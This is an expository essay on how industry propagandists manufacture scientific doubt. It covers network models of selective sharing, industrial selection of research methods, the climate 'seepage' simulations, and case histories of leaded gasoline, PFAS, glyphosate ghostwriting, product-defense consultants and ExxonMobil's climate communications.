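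Suppose a propagandist sends only the 17 misleading studies to a policymaker who has seen no others. Even if each one has 4 successes, they will lower her confidence in the truth from 50 percent to about one in a million. Every study she received is accurate. Her mistake is to treat them as a fair sample, and she could correct it if she knew how many studies the scientists had run, which a complete public register would show. If the true success rate were 40 percent, about 63 of the 100 studies would have had success rates below half. Only 17 did, and that low count is evidence that the action works.

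### Listening to scientists and to a propagandist

Real policymakers also hear from scientists. In the model, policymakers start out skeptical of the new action. Each one listens to a fixed number of scientists and to the propagandist, who sees every scientist's results and passes on only the unfavorable ones. Weatherall and colleagues call this practice selective sharing and describe the outcome as a tug of war.

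In the same example, which way the policymaker drifts depends on how many scientists she hears from directly. A study's score, its successes minus its failures, determines how far it moves the odds. The average study of 10 trials scores +2, and the average misleading one about −2.8. If 100 scientists each run a study, the propagandist can pass on about 17 misleading ones, with a total score of about −47. If the policymaker also hears directly from 20 of the scientists, their studies add about +40, so on average she will drift toward the false belief. Hearing from 30 adds about +60, so on average she will drift toward the truth.

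If the true success rate were 55 percent, she would have to hear from nearly 80 of the 100 scientists. If the rate were 60 percent and each study had 100 trials, hearing from one scientist would be enough. Small effects and small studies therefore help the propagandist a great deal.

In many of the simulations by Weatherall and colleagues, the scientists reached the correct consensus while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. Adding more scientists did not generally help policymakers who still listened to only a few, because the extra scientists also produced more misleading results for the propagandist to share. When the propagandist was winning, a longer scientific debate misled policymakers further. Earlier work on such networks found that slower communication can help scientists by keeping them from settling too early on a wrong answer, but the resulting delay may harm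 the public.

The propagandist can also run studies and publish only those that point to the wrong conclusion, which Weatherall and colleagues call biased production. This works best when each study is as small as possible. A propagandist who has the money for 1,000 trials could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish only the 400 or so failures. A single study with all 1,000 trials would almost certainly point to the truth, leaving the propagandist nothing to publish.

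Selective sharing is often the better strategy because it is cheaper and harder to detect. In 1954, for example, the tobacco industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed favorable research. Universities unintentionally help by rewarding scientists for publishing often, which encourages small studies. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that funders pay for fewer, larger studies, or that scientists combine their small studies before publishing them.

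A journalist can slow the public's learning just by trying to be fair. In another version of the model, the journalist reports one result for each side in every round. Policymakers still move toward the truth, but more slowly than when the journalist picks two results at random. In the 60 percent example, a balanced pair of studies provides about a quarter as much evidence as a random pair.

From 1949 to 1987, the federal Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to give balanced coverage of controversial subjects. The rule did not apply to print journalists, yet 62 percent of 272 newspaper and magazine articles on passive smoking from 1981 to 1994 concluded that the research was controversial. Only 15 of the 121 studies cited in these articles came from industry-sponsored projects or publications, but about half of the newspaper articles quoted an industry representative.

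Weatherall and colleagues tested their results by varying the number of scientists from 4 to 50, the size of each study from 1 to 1,000 trials and the true success rate from 51 to 70 percent, and the main trends held. In the basic model, a policymaker can count a study twice if it comes from both a scientist and the propagandist. Removing this double counting weakened the propagandist but produced a similar pattern. The researchers discarded one version, with a journalist who reports only surprising findings, because its results depended too much on the size of the studies.

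These checks all assume that policymakers take every result at face value and that the scientists are unbiased. A policymaker who suspected filtering would be harder to mislead, and it might take less misleading evidence to sway one who disliked regulation. The model also leaves out addiction and campaign contributions, so we can't use it to estimate how much of a real delay came from misleading evidence.

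Weatherall and colleagues argue that the model and the historical record together give strong reasons to think the tobacco industry's strategy was an important cause of delay. Their argument works better for secondhand smoke than for smoking. According to their results, when an effect is as large as that of smoking on lung cancer, a propagandist has few studies to share that find no effect. Secondhand smoke has a much smaller effect, which honest small studies would often fail to detect.

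### Funding the right methods

A company can also change which studies scientists produce without asking any of them for a particular result. Holman and Bruner, in *Experimentation by industrial selection*, argue that this requires only that researchers use different methods and that the profession rewards productive researchers. The company funds researchers whose methods already tend to favor its product to do more of the same work. These researchers can then publish more and train more students, who are likely to use their teachers' methods.

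Suppose half the researchers in a field use a method that favors a company's product, and the company's money lets each of them train twice as many successors as the others can. The share of the field using that method will rise to two-thirds in the next generation, 80 percent in the second and 89 percent in the third, even if nobody alters a result or changes their mind.

Holman and Bruner's historical example is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Some researchers judged the drugs by whether patients' heartbeats became more regular, which seemed a reasonable stand-in for survival. By this measure the drugs worked very well. Companies funded these studies and not the ones that counted deaths. When researchers did count deaths, they found that the drugs substantially increased them. In a large American trial reported in 1989, patients taking one of two such drugs died at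 more than twice the rate of patients taking a placebo.

A company can mislead the public by supporting research that uses sound methods. Weatherall and colleagues recount that the tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, a researcher at the National Cancer Institute who showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work helped the industry by drawing attention away from smoking.

Industrial selection could also explain much of the bisphenol A gap. If chemical companies preferred laboratories that already used the insensitive rat, perhaps for their experience in standardized testing, their studies would tend to find no harm even if every scientist was honest. Regulators can then magnify the difference by giving standardized tests more weight. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* criticizes agencies for judging bisphenol A safe mainly on the basis of a few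 industry-funded studies that followed official laboratory rules.

Disclosing the sponsor would do little about industrial selection, because the sponsor changes the makeup of the whole field. Holman and Bruner also caution that independent funding may help less than it seems to. A public agency that rewards past output will favor researchers whose output company money has already increased.

### Can dissent slow down the scientists?

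In the model by Weatherall and colleagues, the propagandist never speaks to the scientists, but climate scientists have heard doubters' arguments for decades. *Seepage*, a 2015 paper by Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues, argued that appeals to uncertainty can influence scientists even as they rebut them. It cited the supposed "pause" in global warming after 1998. By 2018 scientists had published more than 200 papers about the pause, although there was little statistical evidence that warming had significantly slowed. But scientists also study fluctuations because they find them interesting, and several of the *Seepage* researchers later conceded that the evidence for seepage had been circumstantial.

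*Influence and seepage* (Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea with a simulation that gave 1,000 simulated scientists and contrarians the real temperature records from 1950 to 2017. They all started 1 percent confident that the climate was changing. Each year they calculated the recent temperature trend, updated their beliefs and then exchanged trends with one another five times. A trend of b degrees per year multiplied their odds of climate change by 10^b, so 0.02 degrees a year multiplied them by about 1.05.

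The scientists usually looked at the last 15 years. The contrarians looked at only three and subtracted 0.015 from every trend they calculated or heard, which reduces the multiplier in the example from 1.05 to 1.01. The contrarians remained unconvinced, but simulated people who looked at only three years and interpreted them without bias became convinced.

Without contrarians, the simulated scientists were virtually certain of climate change by about 2000. Contrarians could delay this consensus but never prevented it. When they made up 3 percent of the population and 3 percent of the voices, which is about their share among real climate scientists, they had almost no effect. They had a clear effect during the "pause" only when they supplied at least 20 percent of the messages scientists heard. That share is realistic only if bloggers and think tanks count as voices in scientific discussion.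 Lewandowsky and colleagues find this plausible but admit that the influence of such outsiders is hard to measure.

The simulated scientists are also unusually easy to influence. They treat each trend they hear as new evidence, even though everyone is working from much the same temperature record, and they never learn to discount a colleague who always quotes the last three years. Real scientists would probably be better at recognizing repeated evidence and discounting such a colleague. But the simulated contrarians only pass on short-term trends, while real ones have also harassed scientists and demanded their private emails, which may make some scientists more cautious about what they say.

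Lewandowsky and colleagues then added 1,000 members of the public, who could not see the temperatures and relied on what scientists and contrarians told them. The public came to accept climate change even when contrarians made up 20 percent of the voices, as long as contrarians got no more than a proportionate share of attention. When half the messages came from contrarians, the public remained unconvinced.

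The simulated timing was wrong, however. About 20 years before the paper appeared, real Americans already accepted climate change at roughly the rate they did when it was published, long before the simulated public reached that rate. The simulated people also had no political attitudes and no opinion about whom to trust, so they treated every speaker alike.

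## How doubt about chemicals is aimed at regulators

Most people have never heard of most of the chemicals around them, so a manufacturer usually needs to convince a regulatory agency, a court or a committee that sets workplace limits, rather than the public, that a chemical is safe. The arguments are about what dose is harmless, which studies are good enough to count and which statistical test to use. Toxicologists also argue about these questions among themselves, so politicized doubt is harder to recognize here than it was in cigarette advertisements.

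### Leaded gasoline and the Kehoe rule

In 1921, researchers at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead stops car engines from knocking. Three years later, five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that was making the compound. The US surgeon general called a conference in 1925, where the industry's medical adviser, Robert Kehoe, said the companies would give up leaded gasoline if anyone proved it dangerous to the public, but should not have to give it up because of an opinion. This position became known as the Kehoe rule, under which a product stays in use until someone proves harm.

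The rule was all the more one-sided because few people were looking for proof. A government committee examined 252 men and reported in 1926 that it had found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that heavier use might change this and asked for more research at public expense. Instead, General Motors, DuPont and the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, paid for Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. The laboratory produced most of the research on the health effects of leaded gasoline for about four decades.

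Kehoe argued that people naturally absorb and excrete some lead, and that it does no harm below about 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood. To show that lead in the body was natural, he tested farmers in rural Mexico, far from traffic, and found lead in them too. But the farmers ate from lead-glazed pottery, so they were a poor example of people without exposure.

Clair Patterson, the geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth, attacked this idea of a natural level in 1965. His dating method depended on measuring tiny amounts of lead, and he had found that industrial lead contaminated nearly everything he handled. He estimated that the typical American had about 20 micrograms per deciliter, roughly 100 times the natural level. But 20 micrograms was only a quarter of the amount Kehoe considered dangerous, so it looked reassuring by that standard. Neither man had to dispute the other's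 measurements of ordinary Americans, because they disagreed about what to compare those measurements with.

Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and recommended publishing it, expecting other scientists to criticize it harshly. Patterson soon lost research money from the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and in 1971 the National Research Council left him off its panel on lead in the air.

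Herbert Needleman, a pediatrician and psychiatrist, challenged the threshold itself. In 1979, he and his colleagues reported on baby teeth they had collected from more than 2,000 schoolchildren in two Massachusetts towns. They compared 58 children who had a lot of lead in their teeth with 100 who had little. None had obvious lead poisoning, but the high-lead group scored about four points lower on IQ tests after the researchers adjusted for differences between the families.

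Critics reasonably objected that Needleman had left out too many children and had not fully accounted for differences in parenting. An EPA panel initially agreed that the study settled nothing, but the agency accepted the result after Needleman reanalyzed his data. In 1991, two psychologists whom lead companies had hired as expert witnesses accused him of scientific misconduct. Investigators found errors in the paper but cleared him after years of investigation. In 2005, other researchers pooled data on 1,333 children and found that IQ fell fastest at the lowest levels of lead, far below Kehoe's threshold.

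The rule had lost in court long before then, in 1976, when a federal appeals court decided by 5 votes to 4 that the EPA could restrict lead in gasoline because of a significant risk, without first proving that it had harmed anyone. Patterson and Needleman deserve only part of the credit for the decline of leaded gasoline. Lead also ruins catalytic converters, so carmakers that had once defended leaded fuel needed unleaded fuel by 1975. Average blood lead in the United States fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in gasoline lead.

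As with tobacco, much of the evidence about the companies' conduct comes from lawsuits. *Combining Social Science and Environmental Health Research for Community Engagement* describes how the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner obtained a huge number of documents on lead and other poisons by working on lawsuits, and later put them online.

### What 3M and DuPont kept private

Kehoe published his findings, but the makers of PFAS could avoid an argument about safety as long as outsiders had little information. PFAS are a family of long-lasting fluorinated compounds used in nonstick pans, stain-resistant fabric and firefighting foam. In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) compared 39 internal documents, dated from 1961 to 2006, with the published research. Most of the documents concern C8, also called PFOA, which DuPont used to make Teflon.

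| Years | What the companies recorded | What they told others |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–1970 | DuPont's chief of toxicology finds enlarged livers in rats at low doses of related compounds. A later memo calls C8 "highly toxic when inhaled." | Company scientists publish little about it. |
| 1979–1980 | Two dogs die after a single dose of a C8 salt. | 3M's medical director reports fluorochemicals in workers' blood but no ill effects. An internal communications memo compares C8's toxicity to that of table salt. |
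| 1981 | Two of eight babies in a survey of DuPont workers' pregnancies have birth defects. | DuPont tells employees it knows of no evidence that C8 caused birth defects at the company. |
| 1990–1991 | A DuPont laboratory links C8 to testicular tumors in rats. | A draft press release denies any known ill effects in people at the levels detected. |

The pregnancy survey was weak evidence by itself. About 3 percent of American babies have a major birth defect, so two or more of eight babies would have one by chance about 2 percent of the time. But both affected babies had eye defects, which researchers had also reported in exposed rats, and that was a strong reason to study more pregnancies. DuPont moved women out of the exposed areas and, according to Gaber and colleagues, told its staff that the move was a precaution.

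Another document shows how a company can dismiss a worrying result by changing what counts as normal. In 1978, DuPont's physician found that an unusually large share of employees who worked near Teflon had raised liver enzymes. The company had two laboratories repeat the tests. Their results were correlated, but the laboratories defined "normal" differently. DuPont adopted the more permissive definition and concluded that it had no conclusive evidence of a health problem.

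Gaber and colleagues conclude that in this case the companies relied more on "the production of silence" than on manufactured doubt. Silence is particularly effective against regulators, who may know little about a chemical beyond what its maker submits. In 2000, a West Virginia water district that had found C8 in its supply told customers that DuPont had data to support the company's exposure guidelines. US law required companies to report evidence of substantial risk, and in 2004 the EPA took action against DuPont for failing to do so. DuPont settled for about $16.5 million, roughly six days' revenue from the chemical. Scientists did not publicly establish that C8 harms people until 2011, when a panel that DuPont had to fund under another settlement began to report its findings.

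The documents came from Robert Bilott, the lawyer who sued DuPont, so they are probably not a fair sample of the companies' files. They show no campaign to fund favorable studies, but one may still have existed. *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* cites other industry documents that describe a plan to "command the science" on PFAS. In 2003, the Weinberg Group, a consulting firm, advised DuPont to shape the debate over C8 at every level and suggested looking for health benefits from the chemical.

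### How a safe level depends on judgment

Once an agency accepts that a chemical can do harm, it has to decide how much is tolerable. For drinking water, toxicologists usually start with the lowest dose that harmed animals, or the highest that did not, and convert it into a human dose. They then divide by uncertainty factors, often 3 or 10 each, to allow for sensitive people and gaps in the data. The result is the reference dose, the amount someone could take in every day without expected harm. The limit for water is

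limit = reference dose × share of exposure that comes from water ÷ water drunk per kilogram of body weight.

In 2016, the EPA used a reference dose of 20 nanograms per kilogram per day for both C8 and a related compound, PFOS. It assumed that 20 percent of exposure comes from water and that a nursing mother drinks 0.054 liters per kilogram per day. These figures give 74 nanograms per liter, which the agency rounded to 70 parts per trillion. An additional uncertainty factor of 3 would have lowered the result to about 25 parts per trillion.

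Minnesota did add a factor of 3 for PFOS because of possible harm to the immune system. New Jersey went further and based its limit, 13 parts per trillion, on immune effects in animals. According to *Guideline levels*, the EPA declined to do this because it lacked human dosing information and confirmation at low doses, and New Jersey replied that the agency had used the same effect for other chemicals. Scientists with no stake in PFAS could side with either, but a company that has to clean up the water saves money if the EPA's view prevails. It can therefore serve its financial interest using only respectable technical arguments.

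The EPA set enforceable limits of 4 parts per trillion for both compounds in 2024. In 2025, it said it would keep the limits but give water systems until 2031 to comply.

### The glyphosate review and its unnamed writers

Ghost-writing means writing all or part of a paper without being named as an author. The best-documented recent case involves glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weed killer Roundup. In 2000, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review concluding that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans." None of them worked for Monsanto, Roundup's manufacturer.

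A lawsuit made Monsanto's internal emails public in 2017. In one from 2015, an employee suggested saving money on a new paper "by us doing the writing and they would just edit & sign their names," and added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way. The journal did not retract the review until 2025. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that nobody had complained directly to Martin van den Berg, the journal's current co-editor, until Alexander Kaurov and the historian Naomi Oreskes did so in July 2025.

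Kaurov and Oreskes had traced how the review was used, and they summarize their study in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025). The review ranked in the top 0.1 percent of academic papers on glyphosate by citations. Most papers that cited it did not mention that it was ghostwritten, even after 2017, and neither did documents from several health agencies. Senior Wikipedia editors removed notes about the ghostwriting, partly on the grounds that the journal had never retracted the paper.

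Van den Berg retracted the review in November 2025. His reasons were that Monsanto employees appeared to have co-written it without being named, and that it relied on unpublished Monsanto studies when other long-term studies existed. He took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replied that the acknowledgments had thanked Monsanto scientists for their contributions. Williams's college had looked into the charge in 2017 and found no evidence that he broke its rule against ghost-writing. Christopher Borgert, a toxicology consultant, told Undark (2026) that he would expect company staff to give the authors written summaries of the studies. But the 2015 email describes outsiders signing a text that the company itself wrote, and readers could not have learned that from a thank-you for "scientific support."

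Borgert and 65 others have demanded that the journal reverse its decision. Their paper, *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, points out that the notice identifies no scientific error. They say that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, and that later reviews which included them reached the same conclusion. This is a fair defence of the conclusion, but it doesn't answer the concerns about authorship.

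Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis is also examining one of those later reviews, from 2015, and a 2013 paper whose authors appear in the same emails. Authors on both papers stand by their work, and the 2015 paper did name a Monsanto employee as a co-author. Its lead author, Helmut Greim, is one of the 66 who signed the demand. The critics also have interests in the dispute. A foundation that Borgert and colleagues link to anti-industry litigation paid for the citation study, and Jason MacLean, who joined Kaurov and Oreskes in seeking the new retractions, has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate.

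The review probably influenced the largest agencies less than its citation count suggests. Health Canada said the retraction did not affect its conclusions because it had evaluated the underlying data itself, according to DTN's *Glyphosate Once Again in Science Debate* (2025). The European Food Safety Authority had made a similar statement in 2017. Smaller agencies may have relied on the review more. In Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, the toxicologist Ian Shaw says the review influenced a 2016 assessment for New Zealand's regulator.

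### Whether glyphosate causes cancer

This misconduct does not settle whether glyphosate causes cancer. In 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans." The EPA considers it "not likely" to be carcinogenic, and regulators in Canada, Japan and the European Union have also declined to treat it as a carcinogen. The agencies were partly answering different questions. The cancer agency assesses whether a substance can cause cancer under some circumstances, using public evidence. Regulators focus on the doses people encounter, and they also use confidential studies submitted by companies.

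They also disagree about the same evidence. In a study that Monsanto submitted in 1983, groups of about 50 male mice ate either no glyphosate or one of three doses. Pathologists found kidney tumors in one mouse at the middle dose, three at the high dose and none in the other two groups. If glyphosate had no effect, a trend this strong would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. The EPA at first classified glyphosate as a possible human carcinogen. Monsanto then hired a pathologist to look at the slides again, and he reported a tumor in an untreated mouse. With that tumor included, the probability rises to about 6.5 percent, above the usual 5 percent cutoff. In 1991, after more reviews, the EPA reclassified glyphosate as a substance with evidence of no carcinogenicity.

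The choice of test matters just as much. Comparing only the high-dose and untreated mice gives about 12 percent even with the original counts, because it ignores the other groups. *How can the integrity of occupational and environmental health research be maintained* lists using the least powerful tests among the industry's tactics on glyphosate. However, a long animal study examines dozens of organs, so a few apparent trends will appear by chance.

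Studies of people have not settled whether glyphosate causes cancer. A 2018 study of more than 54,000 American pesticide applicators found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the blood cancer in most of the lawsuits. A 2019 analysis that combined it with five other studies estimated a 41 percent higher risk among the most heavily exposed people. About 2 percent of Americans develop this cancer at some point, so a 41 percent increase would raise that to nearly 3 percent. Shaw thinks that glyphosate probably can cause cancer, but that the amount in food is negligible and farm workers face the greater risk. That seems a reasonable reading of mixed evidence, and it would be a stronger reason to better protect people who spray glyphosate than to ban it.

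### Product defense

Most manufacturers don't employ enough specialists to dispute slides and reference doses themselves, so they hire consulting firms such as Exponent, Gradient and Ramboll. Michaels, who ran the US workplace safety agency from 2009 to 2017, calls these firms the "product-defense industry." U.S. Right to Know's *Internal documents reveal pesticide industry science denial and manipulation* quotes him as saying that the industry's experts "use bad science to produce whatever results their sponsors want." He says the firms often obtain the data from a study that found harm and reanalyze them until the harm is no longer statistically significant.

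One way to do this is to change who counts as exposed. Suppose a factory has 1,000 workers, of whom 200 handle a solvent that triples the risk of lung cancer. At ordinary rates, we would expect 2 cases among the 200 and 8 among the other 800. The solvent raises the first number to 6. If it had no effect, 6 or more cases would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time. But if a consultant analyzes the whole workforce together, there are 14 cases where we would expect 10, and 14 or more would occur by chance about 14 percent of the time. The consultant can then truthfully report that the factory's workers had no statistically significant excess of lung cancer.

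Michaels describes the case of Zhang JianDong, a Chinese doctor who in 1987 reported high cancer rates in villages where a smelter had polluted the wells with chromium. A 1997 paper under his name withdrew the conclusion. Consultants at ChemRisk had prepared it while working for a California utility that was being sued over chromium in water. The paper compared the polluted villages with one another and found that cancer did not increase with exposure. The journal retracted the paper in 2006 because it had not disclosed the consultants' role, though they maintained that Zhang had agreed with the analysis. Two years later, California state scientists compared the polluted villages with unpolluted ones nearby and found about 80 percent more deaths from stomach cancer in the polluted villages.

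Companies also demand the raw data behind studies they dislike. If the researchers promised their subjects confidentiality, they may have to refuse, and the company can then argue that regulators should not rely on the study. The EPA adopted a rule in January 2021 that would have given less weight to such studies, but a court struck it down within weeks. Manufacturers have been less willing to publish their own data. Much of the safety evidence on glyphosate, for example, is in regulatory submissions.

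Consultants reply that reanalysis is ordinary science, and it can work well. Industry groups once demanded the data from a Harvard study linking air pollution to early death. The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and carmakers fund jointly, then chose researchers with no stake in the answer to reanalyze the data, and committed to publishing whatever they found. In 2000, they confirmed the original findings. A consultant's client, by contrast, can often keep an unwelcome reanalysis private.

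Agencies make mistakes. From 1977, Congress required cancer warnings on foods containing saccharin because the sweetener caused bladder tumors in rats. Scientists later found that the tumors depended on features of rat urine that humans don't share, and Congress dropped the warning in 2000. Capital Press' *Supreme Court won't review lawsuit over pesticide cancer risk labeling* reports that CropLife America, which represents pesticide makers, says "crying wolf" does real harm. Agencies also err in the companies' favor. In 2022, a federal appeals court ordered the EPA to reconsider its finding that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer.

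### One agency's finding and fifty states' juries

An agency's view of a pesticide now matters even more in the United States. John Durnell, a Missouri man with cancer, had persuaded a jury that Monsanto should have put a cancer warning on Roundup. On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against him 7 to 2. Federal law bars states from requiring pesticide labels "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and the EPA had never required a cancer warning. National Law Review's *SCOTUS* explains that the ruling blocks claims like Durnell's at least where the EPA has evaluated the risk. KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man in fight over Roundup* (2026) reports that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in her dissent that the majority had misread the law and left Durnell without a remedy.

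The court did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer. But a pesticide maker that convinces the EPA can now avoid having to convince juries in 50 states, so influencing how the agency reads the evidence matters more than before. Bayer faced about 65,000 Roundup lawsuits when it proposed a $7.25 billion settlement in February 2026, according to WDET's *How a fake study shaped 25 years of pesticide policy* (2026). The ghost-writing emails became public through such lawsuits, which will probably now be less common.

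The EPA's next decision on glyphosate is due in October 2026. The administration began dismantling the agency's research office in 2025, and Kaurov and Oreskes expect EPA staff to depend more on outside experts and published papers as a result.

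## How ideology joined profit in the climate debate

In the late 1980s, fossil fuel companies faced possible limits on the carbon dioxide from nearly everything they sold. Such limits would depend on legislators and voters, whereas a pesticide maker may need to convince only one agency. In June 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun. Later that year, governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to review the research. Within a year, companies organized against mandatory emissions cuts, and people with no stake in oil or coal joined them because they opposed government regulation.

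### The Global Climate Coalition

*Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) traces the history of the Global Climate Coalition, the first and largest American industry group of its kind. The National Association of Manufacturers started it in June 1989 with 16 members, and it had 79 two years later. On average, oil and gas organizations made up only about 15 percent of the membership, while electric utilities made up about 22 percent, as did coal, steel and rail companies combined. Drexel University's *Exposing the Networks of Climate Action Opposition, It’s Not Just Oil…* (2019) describes Brulle's study of the wider network opposing climate action, in which utilities were also highly influential and conservative political groups were more peripheral.

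The coalition told Congress that the science was uncertain, that cutting emissions would be expensive, and that any agreement had to include developing countries. Its first economic study, in July 1989, estimated that a 20 percent cut in emissions by 2000 would raise power costs by 20 percent for industry and 15 percent for households. In 1992, it held a press conference at which the scientists Patrick Michaels and Fred Singer argued that there was "essentially no scientific evidence for global warming." At that year's Rio summit, it handed out a video claiming that more carbon dioxide would help feed the hungry.

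The coalition recorded $8.3 million in spending between 1994 and 2001, peaking at over $2 million in 1997, when governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol to limit emissions. Brulle told Grist that the campaign "achieved enormous success," but it's hard to say how much of it came from doubt about the science. In July 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries, and a senator could hold those objections while accepting all of the science.

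### A plan to spread uncertainty

Some people in the industry thought arguing about costs was a mistake. In April 1998, Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, circulated a draft plan that he had developed with twelve others. In the plan, *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan*, Walker (1998) complained that industry had "ceded the science and fought on the economic issues," and that this made the United States look selfish. The planners had a survey of 1,100 "informed Americans," 58 percent of whom said they were more likely to oppose the Kyoto treaty after being told that some scientists saw too little evidence of long-term, human-caused climate change.

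The planners would declare victory when average citizens and the media recognized "uncertainties in climate science" and supporters of the treaty appeared out of touch. They proposed to recruit and train five scientists who had not been prominent in the debate, and to brief science writers in the 20 largest media markets. They also wanted to supply schools with teaching materials, partly to impede later measures like Kyoto. They budgeted $600,000 for media work, $300,000 for outreach and $5 million over at least two years for a data center as an alternative to the IPCC.

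Climate Files' *1998 American Petroleum Institute Global Climate Science Communications Team Action Plan* records that the plan leaked the same month. The plan was a draft without secure funding, so it isn't evidence that anyone carried it out. Some of the planners may have been sincere, since they wrote that "most true climate scientists" thought the science did not support the treaty. But they proposed to measure progress by how many people came to see the science as uncertain, regardless of what new research might find.

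### Exxon's research and Mobil's advertisements

Exxon had studied climate change since the late 1970s. In a 1982 briefing for its managers, it estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 1.3 to 3.1°C, and that nobody was likely to detect a warming trend before 1995. Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared such documents with the company's "advertorials," paid advertisements in the style of editorials that ran in *The New York Times*.

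The two researchers coded 187 documents by whether each one acknowledged or doubted that climate change is real and human-caused. When they separately coded the same sample of documents, they agreed on 93 percent of the passages. They treated doubts that the planet was warming as reasonable in documents from 1990 or earlier, and doubts that humans were the cause as reasonable in documents from 1995 or earlier, because the IPCC first reached those conclusions in those years.

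| Type of document | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming | Expressed doubt, alone or with acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 47 of 72 | 39 | 8 |
| Other publications | 35 of 47 | 23 | 12 |
| Internal documents | 20 of 32 | 16 | 4 |
| Advertorials | 26 of 36 | 3 | 23 |

The figure for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without that allowance, 11 of the 18 documents that took a position both acknowledged and doubted human-caused warming, 3 only acknowledged it and 4 only doubted it. Exxon's scientists expected warming but were unsure how much or when, as were most scientists outside the company. All but two of the internal documents predate the IPCC's 1990 report, while the advertorials began in 1989. The company's advertisements therefore promoted doubt mostly after the scientific reasons for it had weakened.

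Mobil told readers in 1997 that climate science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action that could plunge economies into turmoil." In 2000, an ExxonMobil advertorial titled "Unsettled Science" used a graph of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the North Atlantic. Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist who had published the data, called this use "very misleading" because one patch of ocean does not represent the planet.

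According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, ExxonMobil mainly objected that the study attributed Mobil's advertisements to Exxon, though the two companies merged only in 1999. Vijay Swarup, a vice president, also argued that the researchers had examined a tiny share of the advertorials, "cherry-picked" by the activist group Greenpeace.

The alleged cherry-picking made little difference to the result. For a 2020 addendum, Supran and Oreskes searched newspaper archives and gathered 1,448 advertisements, most of which had nothing to do with climate change. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 28 (72 percent) expressed doubt, compared with 81 percent in the original sample.

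The point about the merger is stronger, because if Exxon's scientists accepted the science while Mobil's advertisements disputed it, neither company had necessarily contradicted itself. But Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, cite a 1983 Mobil report which said that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the planet by 1.7 to 3.3°C, and that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. In 1995, Mobil helped write a primer for the Global Climate Coalition that rejected the contrarians' theories as unconvincing, but the coalition left that rebuttal out of the version it distributed. The merged company also continued to publish doubts about climate science under its own name.

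Both sides had interests in the dispute. The Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity, helped pay for the study, and ExxonMobil paid a specialist in content analysis for a critical review of it, which the company used in court. The documents are public, so readers can check the coding themselves.

### How good the company's projections were

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested the 16 temperature projections they found in 12 internal company memos and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003. Exxon's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the 16 projections, often with outside researchers.

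For each projection, the researchers calculated the expected warming per decade and compared it with the actual warming through 2019. They counted a projection as accurate if the difference was within the margin of error. Because a model can also go wrong when its user misjudges future emissions, they made a second comparison that adjusted for the carbon dioxide that actually accumulated. Depending on the method, 63 to 83 percent of the projections were accurate. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04, about the same as those from independent models of the period.

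A projection with wide error bars is more likely to count as accurate, so the researchers also calculated a skill score, which compares the model's errors with those from predicting no change in temperature. A score of 0 percent means the model did no better than that prediction, and 100 percent means it was perfect. The company's projections averaged 67 to 75 percent, so their typical errors were roughly a quarter to a third as large as those from predicting no change.

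Scientific American reports the company's answer that the findings show only that its scientists kept pace with evolving research. This is close to what Supran and colleagues concluded about the scientists. The disagreement is about executives such as Lee Raymond, Exxon's chief executive, who said in 1999 that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or more often, sheer speculation," as Fortune (2023) recounts. Raymond could not have known in 1999 that the projections would hold up through 2019, and reasonable people could still argue about how far to trust a model. But "sheer speculation" was an unfair description of methods that his own scientists had used in peer-reviewed papers. (Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, which is a reason to check their judgments but doesn't change the temperature record.)

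### The physicists of the Marshall Institute

Profit explains why an oil company would promote doubt about climate change. It is a weaker explanation for why the four physicists at the center of Oreskes and Conway's *Merchants of Doubt* did so. Frederick Seitz had been president of the National Academy of Sciences, and Robert Jastrow had founded NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies. William Nierenberg directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, and Fred Singer had worked on rockets and weather satellites.

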